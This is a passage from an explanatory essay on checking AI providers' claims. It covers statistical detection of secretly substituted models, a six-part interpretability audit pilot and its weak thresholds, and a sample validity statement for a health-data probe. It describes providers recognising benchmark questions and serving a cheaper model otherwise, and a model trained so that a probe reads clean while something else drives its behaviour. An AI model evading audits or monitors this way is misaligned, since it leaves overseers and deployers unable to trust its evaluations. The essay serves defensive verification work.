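A hash identifies a file, but the provider might serve a different one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied providers that bill for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. A provider might compress the model, substitute another for a random share of requests, or recognise benchmark questions and use the real model only for those. This matters to the lender even if it doesn't suspect fraud, because an unannounced change made to save computing costs would also invalidate a probe's measured error rates.

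Tests on outputs have trouble telling a substituted model from an honest change of settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a way to separate them using only the returned text, by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Suppose the average surprise score is normally 1.0. A provider that raises the temperature, a setting that makes replies more varied, might move every reply to 1.2. A provider that sends 10% of requests to another model might leave 90 replies in 100 at 1.0 and produce ten at 3.0. The average is 1.2 in both cases, but only the substitution produces a group of very surprising replies.

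In tests on real services and constructed mixtures, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries while controlling false alarms. But it requires calculating how unlikely each reply is under the advertised model, which is easiest when the model's weights are public. For a closed model, a lender would probably need help from the provider, which is the party being tested.

If the lender receives probe scores, a simpler check is to keep 200 old summaries and have the provider score them every week. The scores should barely change if the model and probe stay the same, so if they shift, the lender can ask what changed. Because a dishonest provider could recognise the 200 texts, the lender should mix them in with its normal traffic and replace some from time to time. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments (TEEs) for stronger proof, though these reduce performance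 somewhat and help only if providers adopt them.

### The six-part pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that combines several of these methods, described in enough detail for two laboratories to carry it out independently. Their example is a claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

1. **Claim.** The provider states a behaviour and a context, in a form that the verifier can test on examples the provider has not seen.
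2. **Evidence.** The provider supplies a probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, an experiment that identifies components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.
3. **Thresholds.** The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95. Disabling the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison before and after training must show an increase. The verifier or another independent body sets these minimums, and a contract may only make them stricter.
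4. **Reproduction.** The verifier repeats all three analyses inside a TEE, using the provider's published code.
5. **Budget.** Both sides agree on a limit beforehand, such as one day on an H100, a GPU common in data centres. This stops the verifier from searching endlessly for a failure and the provider from adding ever more analysis.
6. **Publication.** The verifier publishes the result whether the evidence was reproduced fully, partly or not at all.

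The pilot's best features are the independent minimums and the duty to publish failures, because both limit a provider's freedom to choose a flattering result. The thresholds are weaker than they look. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%. If refusal rates vary between test sets with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a component passes when disabling it lowers refusals from 96% to 93%, which leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. Even if safety training had no effect on the probe's direction, random noise would produce a small increase about half the time.

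Seth and Sankarapu estimate that probes and smaller experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They call it aspirational to run full experiments on models with more than 405 billion weights, or to make any comparison that needs the model from before safety training. The upper end of the feasible range seems optimistic. One of the two works they cite in support is the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, which ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is more than a single H100 GPU can hold, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that trusted execution environments could not yet span several GPUs.

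No developer or verifier appears to have published a run of the full pilot by early December 2026. Related work that year was either broader, like the evaluators' access to Anthropic, or narrower, like the prototypes for proving a single computation.

### Whether a pass would mean much

The pilot risks giving official approval to a poor explanation. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) had already warned in *Interpretability as Alignment* of "explanation theater", meaning compelling explanations that fail under scrutiny and create false confidence in an audit. Seth and Sankarapu respond by requiring all three lines of evidence to agree.

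Agreement between three lines of evidence is much more convincing if their errors are independent. Suppose each line would wrongly support a false claim 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three would do so 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If a shared flaw, such as test prompts that all contain the word "virus", misleads all three in 10% of cases, and their errors are otherwise independent, the rate rises to about 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008). Shared flaws are likely in the pilot because one provider supplies all three lines, for one model and one definition of the behaviour.

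Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a provider might also train a model so that a probe gives a clean reading while something else drives the model's behaviour. They think three lines make such gaming harder, which is probably true, but they leave resistance to it for future standards to address.

The verifier could test the reply by running the same protocol on models with a known fault. For example, the provider could fine-tune a copy to give in to harmful requests phrased in an unusual way, and the verifier could check whether that copy still passes. If it does, a pass is weak evidence about the original. None of the six parts requires such a control. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if pilots failed to separate well-behaved models from sophisticated misaligned ones better than behavioural tests do. The pilots would need control models to find this out.

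Much of this is unnecessary when a deployer uses a probe as a detector. A lender that wants to catch unsupported figures needs reliable error rates and confirmation that the provider is still running the same probe on the same model, but it does not need to know whether the relevant direction emerged in safety training.

### The statement a deployer should receive

Seth and Sankarapu would like a provider's submission under the EU AI Act to include, by 2028, a certificate from a 72-hour audit. The certificate would list a probe's AUROC, the effect of disabling components and a hash of the TEE's software. A regulator might find this useful, but a deployer could not tell from the certificate how many false alarms to expect or when to stop relying on it.

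The table shows a fuller statement for an invented probe that detects health data in an insurer's emails.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe catches at least 90% of emails that contain health data and flags at most 2% of the others. The claim does not cover whether the model uses health data when it labels an email. |
| Version | Hosted model 4.1 and probe 2, with the hash of each; threshold 0.7 |
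| Population tested | A random sample of 4,000 English emails to the claims department from July to September 2026, of which 500 contained health data |
| Recall | 465 of 500, or 93.0% (95% interval 90.4% to 94.9%) |
| False-positive rate | 42 of 3,500, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.9% to 1.6%) |
| Who checked it | An audit firm that the insurer chose and paid. Two of its employees labelled the emails without seeing the scores. The firm reran the probe in a TEE and got the same result on 3,998 emails. |
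| Known failures | Of the 35 missed emails, 19 mention an illness only indirectly, as in "since my operation". In emails of more than 1,000 words, the probe caught 24 of 33. |
| What ends its validity | A new model version, fine-tune or compression; a new probe or threshold; emails in another language or from another department; a failed monthly check; or 31 March 2027, whichever comes first |

Whether the test supports the claim depends on the intervals. Here the lower end of the interval for recall is just above the promised 90%. If the sample had contained only 100 emails with health data and the probe had caught 93, the interval would have run from about 86% to 97%, and the auditor could not have confirmed the claim.

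A fine-tune ends the statement's validity, even if the provider considers it minor, because it can change the activations the probe reads. An update can leave a probe's AUROC almost unchanged while multiplying its false alarms at a fixed threshold. The insurer cannot see most of these changes, so its contract should require the provider to announce them in advance. If each reply carried a signed hash of the model, as in the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the insurer's software could detect a new version without relying on the announcement.

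The monthly check covers changes in the emails themselves. In the test, about 1% of unflagged emails contained health data (35 of 3,493), so employees who read 300 unflagged emails a month should find about three misses. The insurer could stop relying on the probe if they find eight or more. That would happen in about one month in 100 if the share of misses had not changed, and in about two months out of three if it had tripled. Until the auditor has retested the probe, the insurer could use a text classifier that it has tested itself, or have employees read the emails.
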